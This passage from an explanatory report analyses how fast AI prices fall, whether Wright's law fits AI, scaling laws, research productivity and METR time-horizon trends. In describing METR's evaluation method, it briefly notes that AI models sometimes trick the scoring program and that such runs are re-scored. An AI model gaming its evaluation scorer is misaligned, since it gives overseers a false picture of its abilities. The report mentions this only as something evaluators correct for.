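| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates for algorithms and differ mainly on margins. This similarity is some reason to trust the figure of about threefold a year, but the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also depends on leaving out uncompetitive models. Among all open-weight models, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced.

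The hardware figure assumes that the price of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. It is based on an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, a slightly smaller gain of 1.3 times. Arithmetic speed may also understate how much chips have improved for running AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the improvement attributed to algorithms may therefore come from hardware.

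"Algorithms" here covers everything left over, including better training data and distillation. Some of it is cost that companies have moved from running models to training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more computation in training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run at the same performance. The customer pays less per answer, but the company has spent more before selling the first one. Wright's aircraft costs had no close equivalent to this shift.

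### How fast are algorithms improving?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of AI performance. In a well-known early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months.

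Most later estimates are faster. Tadepalli compares four:

- the computation needed to run a language model at a fixed score fell 3.2-fold a year (from Gundlach and colleagues' price data)
- the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, or 2.7-fold a year
- the computation needed to classify images to a fixed standard halved every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year
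- improvements that help models of every size equally came to only about 1.1-fold a year.

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight and gets an average of 2.5-fold a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), instead cites Gundlach and colleagues' threefold figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for training.

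The fourth estimate is so low because it leaves out most of the progress. It comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), also led by Gundlach. His team retrained old designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which about 2,700-fold came from changes that save more computation in larger models. Two of these changes could explain most of the progress from 2017 to 2023: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data.

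Small models gained much less from these changes. Developers got the full benefit because they were building much larger models, with computing budgets that grew about fourfold a year. If this is right, algorithmic progress may depend more on growing computing budgets than on time, and it could slow if those budgets stopped growing. The team had to extrapolate from small experiments to the largest models, so the split is uncertain.

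### How does this compare with other technologies?

Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has been getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computation, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century to 1973. These multiples make sense only as ratios of logarithmic rates. Read that way, they imply that batteries got about 13% cheaper a year and electricity about 5%, compared with 92% for AI.

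Hard disks had the fastest price decline in Lafond and colleagues' table, at 45% a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, or 80% to 90%, which is much faster. Zhu's estimate is 52%, only a little faster than hard disks. AI prices are therefore falling at or beyond the fast end of the historical range, depending on whether one follows the cheapest model or the whole market.

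The comparison isn't quite fair to the older technologies, because their rates are averages over decades, while AI's covers about three years. Also, much of AI's progress is in software, and Singh and colleagues' patent-based estimates for the fastest software fields exceed a threefold gain per year, though hardly anyone has measured such fields directly.

### Has anyone fitted Wright's law to AI?

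No sound estimate of Wright's law for AI appears to exist. Some writers assume that the law applies. Metavert's *Wright's Law*, for example, describes the aggressive pricing of AI services as a way to gain production experience. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) likens planning the training of a language model to using Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft", but does not fit the curve to AI costs. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted price data and found that token prices for the cheapest class of model halve every 1.1 years. That is a trend over time, so it tests the generalised Moore's law rather than Wright's law.

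It is hard to fit a learning curve to AI partly because no one has settled what to count as its cumulative production. An aircraft factory can count the aircraft it has built, but an AI company makes models that generate tokens on chips made by other companies. Counting models, tokens or chips would each give a different learning curve. The table gives ω, the exponent in Wright's law, for four possible measures of output, assuming that prices fall 13-fold or 5-fold a year. Each value is the yearly change in the logarithm of price divided by the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative output.

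| Candidate for cumulative production | Growth per year | Cost reduction per doubling, if price falls 13-fold a year | If price falls 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by Google | about 12.6-fold | 50% | 36% |
| Computation used to train the largest models | 5-fold | 67% | 50% |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4-fold | 72% | 55% |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | 2.6-fold | 84% | 69% |

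These figures are only illustrative, because they combine data from different periods and all but the token figure assume that the cumulative total grows as fast as the quantity in the second column. Still, they show how much the result depends on which quantity and price decline we choose. AI has an ordinary learning curve, slightly less steep than the one for transistors, if we count tokens and use the slower price decline. But it improves far more per doubling than any technology in Lafond and colleagues' table if we count chips and use the faster decline.

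Each candidate measure of experience has a flaw. Tokens from different models are not the same product. Total training computation counts failed and successful models equally. Spending is partly circular as a measure because it already includes the price of computation. Chips may measure the experience of chip makers better than that of AI developers.

Tadepalli's study of whether AI could speed up its own development contains the closest thing to a published experience curve for AI. It estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which corresponds to a cost reduction of about 52%. But the estimate uses research effort where an experience curve would use production, and it is a ratio of two growth rates rather than a fit to a long series. It also depends heavily on how one counts researchers. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading laboratories,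 about 2.4-fold a year. Using the growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, about 23% a year, would raise the gain per doubling to more than 20-fold.

### Could the data tell Wright from Moore?

The two laws give nearly the same forecasts when cumulative output grows steadily, so testing one against the other requires a change in the growth rate of production. AI may provide such a change. According to figures cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and 3,200 trillion in May 2026. Monthly volume grew about 50-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second.

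If tokens are the right measure, Wright's law predicts that the price will fall more slowly, though only after a delay, because growth in the cumulative total still reflects the earlier surge. The generalised Moore's law predicts no change in the rate of decline. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions against each other. The data are limited to one company's token counts and a few years of prices, and estimates of how fast those prices fell differ widely.

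The difference between new and old capabilities is weaker evidence of a learning curve. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fall fastest at the highest benchmark scores. Wright's law could explain this, since cumulative output doubles quickly when a product is new. But new capabilities may also start with high profit margins and wasteful methods that are easy to fix, so their prices would fall quickly regardless of production volume.

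A steep fall in price is therefore not evidence of learning by doing. Part of the fall comes from chip makers and part from thinner margins. Research spending has risen along with token sales, and people also use more tokens when they are cheaper. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which token costs halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450%.

Hernandez and Brown's result is more direct evidence that AI can improve without large-scale production. The 44-fold gain came before companies sold language-model tokens in large numbers, and Funk and Magee likewise found technologies that improved before anyone produced them commercially. Companies may since have learned to run models more cheaply by serving millions of customers, but no study has isolated that effect the way Lafond and colleagues isolated the effect of experience in wartime production.

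### Why AI bills can still rise

The best available capability gets more expensive to use even as old capabilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if a given amount of computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one did. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending. One version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

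Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons why the cost of using AI may rise. Models may use more computation on the same task, or they may do larger tasks that would also have taken a person longer. Only the first makes AI less competitive with human labour. For example, spending $100 on AI to replace a week of human work can be better value than spending $1 to replace five minutes.

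High prices at the frontier may not last long. If a new capability costs $1,000 per task, its price would fall to $1 in a little over four years at a 5-fold annual decline, or in less than three years at a 13-fold decline. Epoch AI cautions that the decline could slow, because a model below some minimum size probably cannot be a capable agent, however good its training.

Carollo and colleagues report that strong demand pushed up the prices of memory chips and other goods that data centres need in 2026. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation in the United States. Higher hardware prices matter for AI because equipment and buildings make up most of the cost of running it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If it lasted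 five years, the upfront cost would be about nine-tenths of the total.

More expensive hardware would slow the fall in AI prices but would not necessarily reverse it. Suppose computation became 50% more expensive over a year instead of 30% cheaper, while algorithms and margins kept changing at the rates Gundlach and colleagues estimated for GPQA Diamond. The price of achieving a given score on that benchmark would still fall about 2.5-fold, instead of 5.3-fold.

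## What keeps AI improving, and what would slow it?

Falling prices make existing AI abilities cheaper to use, but the best models have become more capable because developers have put far more resources into each new generation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to this progress: computation, algorithms and data. Computation is the easiest to count, and researchers have measured how much models improve when developers use more of it.

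### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's error and the computation, data or size used to train it. For computation, the usual form is:

error = a × (computation)^(−b) + floor

A language model's error measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. Some error would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody writes in a perfectly predictable way, and this remaining error is called the floor. The error above the floor is the reducible error, and b determines how steeply it falls as computation increases.

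Researchers estimate b by training models of the same design with different amounts of computation. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, report that b usually lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as much computation, which is about a million times as much for b = 0.05, a thousand times for b = 0.1, and a hundred times for b = 0.15.

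Wright's law is also a power law, but it is based on experience from all units ever made, while a scaling law is based on the resources that go into a single model. To get the lower error that a scaling law predicts, a developer has to pay for an entire larger training run, however many models it has trained before. Experience from earlier models helps mainly by improving the algorithms, which lets the same amount of computation achieve more.

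A small fall in error can accompany a large gain in ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon followed a power law in training computation, with an exponent of about 0.45, so ten times the computation made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relation flattened slightly among the largest models, and the team had to infer some of the time horizons from benchmark scores.

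### Steady gains from exponential inputs

A power law with a small exponent b implies sharply diminishing returns, yet progress can still look steady from year to year. If computation grows fivefold a year and b = 0.05, the reducible error falls by about 8% a year and halves in 8.6 years. With b = 0.15, it falls by 21% a year and halves in 2.9 years. In both cases the error falls by a constant percentage each year, as in the generalised Moore's law.

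The improvement is steady entirely because of how fast computation grows. If a developer instead started with one unit of computation and added one unit each year, halving the error at b = 0.05 would take about a million years.

The inputs have grown exponentially so far. The figures below on computation and chips come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and those on company spending come from its *Leading AI companies*, both updated in November 2026. Whitfill and colleagues cite the figure for OpenAI's staff.

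| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computation | 3-fold |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6-fold |

The first three rows are consistent with each other. If each year developers spend 3.5 times as much and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, total computation should grow about 5.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of that growth and better chips for only a quarter. Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on computation and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

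Developers have also made training runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers trained on more chips at once.

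### How much do researchers contribute?

Designing new models requires people, or increasingly AI systems, to direct the work. Douglas and Verstyuk tried to measure the contribution of human researchers over several decades. They built an index of the state of the art in machine learning, similar to a stock-market index, from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. The index rises when researchers beat the best score on a benchmark or introduce a new one, so it partly measures how active the field is.

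They then modelled research output with a standard formula from economics:

output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A stands for everything else that affects productivity. The exponents come from the accounts of American research organisations, where about 80% of the value produced goes to employees. Under the usual assumption that firms pay for each input according to what it contributes, labour's exponent is 0.8.

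AI patents and papers have doubled about every ten years, while computing power has doubled about every two. The formula could explain this difference, because in it each doubling of computing power raises output by a factor of 2^0.2, or 15%. Output therefore doubles after five doublings of computing power, which take ten years. Doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 74%.

The arithmetic works only if the number of researchers stays the same. If that number also grew by 5% a year, output would double in a little over six years under the formula. The full model uses actual employment figures and fits the long-run data fairly well, though most steadily rising series would fit one another fairly well.

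Recent progress has been faster than the ten-year doubling. The index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, and since 2012 patents have grown about as fast. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has been taking a larger share of the world's computers. As rough evidence, they cite the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. AI's share can't exceed 100%, so its growth can't speed up progress forever.

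The exponent of 0.8 is the weakest part of the model because it describes scientific research in general, whereas AI laboratories spend unusually large sums on computation. Whitfill and colleagues use a lower estimate, about 0.67, for the role of OpenAI's staff in finding better algorithms. This still gives people a larger role than computation in that work.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

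More researchers do not always bring faster progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in various fields by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers. They found it falling almost everywhere they looked. Keeping chip density doubling at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

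*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a post on the blog What's New Under the Sun, reviews this and related evidence. Research on maize and soybean yields grew at least sixfold, yet the yields rose no faster. Exceptions include long periods when cotton and wheat yields grew steadily with no increase in research. One objection is that researchers may have turned to goals that the yield or density figures don't measure. But this would explain the whole decline in research productivity for chips only if the share of research devoted to density had fallen from 100% to about 5%, which is hard to believe.

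The same review describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu that applied the test to machine learning. The number of people publishing on computer vision had risen about tenfold, but progress on its benchmarks had not sped up. The results were similar for language processing and for machine learning on graphs. Tadepalli suggests this is because researchers can make each discovery only once. For instance, they have already removed duplicated text from training data and cannot get that gain again.

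In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated how much efficiency grows in the long run for each 1% growth in research effort.

| Field | Growth in efficiency per 1% growth in research |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | about 0.25% |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83% |
| Computer vision | 1.4% (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6% (0.5 to 3.7) |

The brackets give 90% intervals. Research effort seems to yield more progress in AI than in the economy as a whole, but the intervals are wide and the result depends on who counts as a researcher. Ideas can still be getting harder to find even if the value is above 1. In this model, steady growth still requires research effort to keep growing.

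Erdil and colleagues also found that, in data for the whole economy, research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that the effects of research are hard to separate from those of past discoveries. For this purpose, 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations. The team could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect. It would be strange if research did nothing, but the precise rate at which ideas get harder to find is much less certain than the 18-fold figure suggests. Wright's law has the same problem when production data are smooth.

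### What can record-breaking tell us?

Benchmark records give another view of diminishing returns, although few benchmarks have enough of them to study. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, therefore started with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They had 1,731 world records in 25 categories. Successive improvements shrank according to a power law:

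size of improvement ≈ k × (number of the record)^β

k is a constant, and an improvement's size is the fall in the logarithm of the record time. For speedruns, β was about −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about 12% as large as the first.

They then fitted the same kind of curve to machine-learning benchmarks, measuring each improvement on the logit scale. In the full dataset of 1,552 improvements across 435 benchmarks, β was about −0.57, so the tenth improvement would be about 27% as large as the first, a slower decline than in speedrunning.

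Erdil and Sevilla tested the curves by using them to predict records they had left out of the fit. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicts no improvement, using a measure that gives extra weight to large errors.

| What they predicted | Error if expecting no change | Error using the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Size of later speedrun improvements | 3.33% | 3.20% |
| Speedrun record eight weeks ahead | 3.99% | 3.17% |
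| Latest improvement on a machine-learning benchmark | 24.0% | 16.9% |

The power law beat the assumption of no change each time, but that assumption is easy to beat. On the first task, a simple moving average of past improvements scored 3.32%, and the data were too noisy to show that the power law was better. On the benchmarks, a curve with exponential decay did almost as well as the power law, at 17.3%. The study is good evidence that returns diminish, but only weak evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

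If β is below −1, improvements shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and records approach a limit. The estimated value of −0.57 gave no sign of one. However, the benchmark data end in 2021, and Erdil and Sevilla expect most benchmarks to have a floor that would eventually slow progress. Under their model, about one improvement in fifty would also be ten times larger than recent ones.

In both speedrunning and machine learning, the time between records stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. If people had made random attempts at a constant rate, it would have grown exponentially, because each record would have taken about 2.7 times as many attempts as the one before. So either the number of attempts was growing very fast or people were learning from earlier records instead of trying things at random. In machine learning, both probably happened.

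### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than the chip industry partly because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total.

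Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the total, this spending would have to more than double each year for them to keep increasing their computing power fourfold annually. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this growth cannot continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

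Revenue pays for much of this growth, and its own growth may slow too. The natural reason to expect this, as Epoch AI describes it, is that companies tripling or quadrupling in size each year will eventually run out of easy technical gains and new customers.

Electricity limits AI's growth less than money does because chips keep getting more efficient. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, while their computing power grew about fourfold a year. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies cannot quickly make up a shortage.

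### What would happen if they slowed?

If growth in computation slowed from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, it would be half as fast on a logarithmic scale. The 2.2-fold rate is close to the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of new chips. A scaling law implies that the reducible error would then keep falling, but half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues predict that time horizons would also grow half as fast. In their model, better algorithms would not make up the difference, because developers find them by running experiments, which also take computation. Even if staff numbers kept rising as before, time horizons would grow about 45% more slowly.

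The formula from Douglas and Verstyuk implies a milder slowdown. If staff grow 1.6-fold a year and computing power fivefold, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of research output by only about 23%. The two studies measure different outputs, but most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how much researchers can achieve without more computation. If Bloom and colleagues are right, hiring would have to keep growing faster than results, so a company could not maintain the pace with a research team of fixed size.

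Whitfill and colleagues also used OpenAI's projections of its own spending to estimate that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. These dates already look too late, because they are based on time horizons doubling every seven months, and Tadepalli now gives a range of four to seven months. If time horizons began growing faster while computation kept growing at its old rate, computation cannot fully explain their growth.

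A freeze in spending on training would slow progress more sharply. Computation would then grow only as fast as chips improved, at 1.49-fold a year, which is about a quarter of the current pace on a logarithmic scale. With b = 0.15, halving the reducible error would take nearly 12 years instead of three.

### Could new methods take over?

All of these forecasts extrapolate from existing methods, so they may be too pessimistic. In Singh and colleagues' explanation of S-curves, one design reaches its limits while another keeps the wider technology improving. Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, are a recent example in AI. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. But reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, so part of the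 gain came from adding another costly input.

New methods may also fail to make up for a slowdown in scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the best innovations mostly help large models. If that remains true, a company that stopped scaling up would gain less from the next innovation.

Some methods bring large gains with few extra resources. In 2020, Stockfish's programmers added a small neural network to evaluate chess positions, and the program's efficiency jumped far above its earlier trend. Erdil and colleagues simulated Stockfish's history with a model that allowed for sudden jumps, but jumps that large rarely appeared.

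## Is AI capability growing exponentially, levelling off or speeding up?

The inputs to AI have grown exponentially, but capability may not have. The main evidence on whether the best AI systems improve at a steady percentage rate comes from time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Unlike most benchmark scores, time horizons have no maximum.

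### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
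2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR lacks reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
3. An AI model, with software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and re-score them.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
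5. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Rearranging a formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions, it is:

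chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew little about the projects beforehand, so their times are closer to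 a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code.

### How fast have time horizons grown?

METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, for models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
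| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Kinniment and colleagues also found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, so reaching 27 hours 20 months later means doubling every 4.2 months, roughly in line with the recent estimates.

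Some of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. For models since 2023, the old collection gives a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gives 131. METR's more exact figure for the long-run trend is 196 days, so about half of the drop to 131 came from looking only at newer models and half from changing the tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper.

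The other half of the speed-up is probably real. Before METR changed its tasks, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) already put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted an S-curve, but its turning point was far in the future.

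A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. The best model available in early June 2025, around the fitted curve's inflection point, was OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes. Grok 4 reached 109 minutes in July. The fitted curve therefore implies that horizons will level off at about twice these lengths, between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation. In their second model, an AI system's horizon is the product of two abilities:

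horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the ability that a reasoning model's extra training adds, which is zero for other models. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The two abilities multiply because reasoning adds little to a weak base model but a lot to a good one.

In the fitted model, the turning point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If this is right, base ability was levelling off around the time OpenAI released its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and better reasoning then kept total ability rising.

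They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially before the first turning point, more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all after the last. With four identical components, the total grows at first at four times the rate of a single one, then three times, and so on down to zero. Someone who looked only at the total could easily mistake a series of temporary gains for a permanent trend.

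### How good is the fit?

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, with errors measured in minutes. The last column gives the square root of that figure, which is roughly how many minutes a curve is typically off by.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
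| Base × reasoning, with flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve was the only one of the five models fitted to minimise this particular error, so its much lower error doesn't by itself show that it is the best model. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-ability models to the results of individual tasks. The last row shows how much this difference in fitting matters. METR's exponential is almost a special case of the model in that row, with the reasoning term set to zero, so the larger model could not have had eight times the exponential's error if both had been fitted to minimise it.

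Measuring error in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10%, or 17 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at zero instead of 5.4 minutes adds only 29. The models of 2025 therefore determine most of the S-curve's shape. Their horizons rose by roughly similar numbers of minutes per month, which fits the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss counts the same for every model.

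Someone could reasonably care more about minutes than percentages, but the measurement error in minutes also grows with the horizon. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes within about five minutes of the estimates is probably fitting noise.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that their models have more parameters than METR's, and present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a rebuttal.

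### The plateau did not arrive

Later measurements rule out a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025 and Ge and colleagues left out, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks, but its interval of 1.8 to 21 hours was too wide to rule out the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling. METR's newer tasks can't explain a horizon at least three times the ceiling, since they raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

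The model with two abilities is harder to test, because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. That exponential doubles every seven months, so extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of roughly six hours in July. If growth had slowed from there, the best models would not have reached 27 hours by November. The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, but METR describes the new ones as harder, which should have made horizons shorter.

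METR's original trend did badly too. The same calculation gives about 9.5 hours for November 2026, so both sides' forecasts were too low.

The argument that a good fit to past data proves little still holds. METR rejects S-curves partly because small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so this instability is expected and doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data. The curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

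The idea that progress comes in waves has also held up reasonably well, but it needs amending to explain why METR's doubling times got shorter. In the simplified model that Ge and colleagues use for their proof, percentage growth can only fall. A wave that begins late and adds more than earlier ones could produce the speed-up, and their fitted model allows for this. Exponential growth would then last only as long as researchers kept finding new methods as productive as reasoning.

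### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the broadest test for a speed-up. It covers four measures:

- Epoch AI's capabilities index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits.

Steady progress appears as a straight line on each of these scales. For time horizons, that line means exponential growth, so a speed-up means growth faster than exponential.

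Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest. Between these were a line with one bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Epoch AI then tested the curves by hindcasting. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given point, checked the curve's forecasts for the following six months, then added one data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than the one Ge and colleagues used, because it judges each curve only on data that weren't used to fit it.

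Progress on the capabilities index, the time horizons and the mathematics index had sped up since 2023. The pair of lines did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI got similar results when it changed which models it included and how it treated the gaps between releases.

Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the data best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained them for. But Epoch AI could have missed a change, because only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models.

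These results support part of Ge and colleagues' explanation, since reasoning models seem to have changed the rate of improvement. But "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more computation per answer and much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic scores of its attempts. The data don't show which change had the largest effect.

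Two straight lines imply that the growth rate rose once and that growth is now exponential at a faster pace. An accelerating curve implies that the rate is still rising, which would bring far larger gains within a few years, and Epoch AI found that several such curves fit the same data nearly as well. METR's later figures give weak support to a single change, since the November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is no shorter than the 89 days METR had estimated in January for models since 2024. The support is weak because the tasks changed between the two estimates. Growth could speed up further if AI begins to do much of the research itself, which METR looked for at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

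### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

When a model's time horizon doubles, it can do tasks that take people twice as long, but those tasks may be much harder or barely harder. This differs from Moore's transistor count, where doubling always means twice as many transistors.

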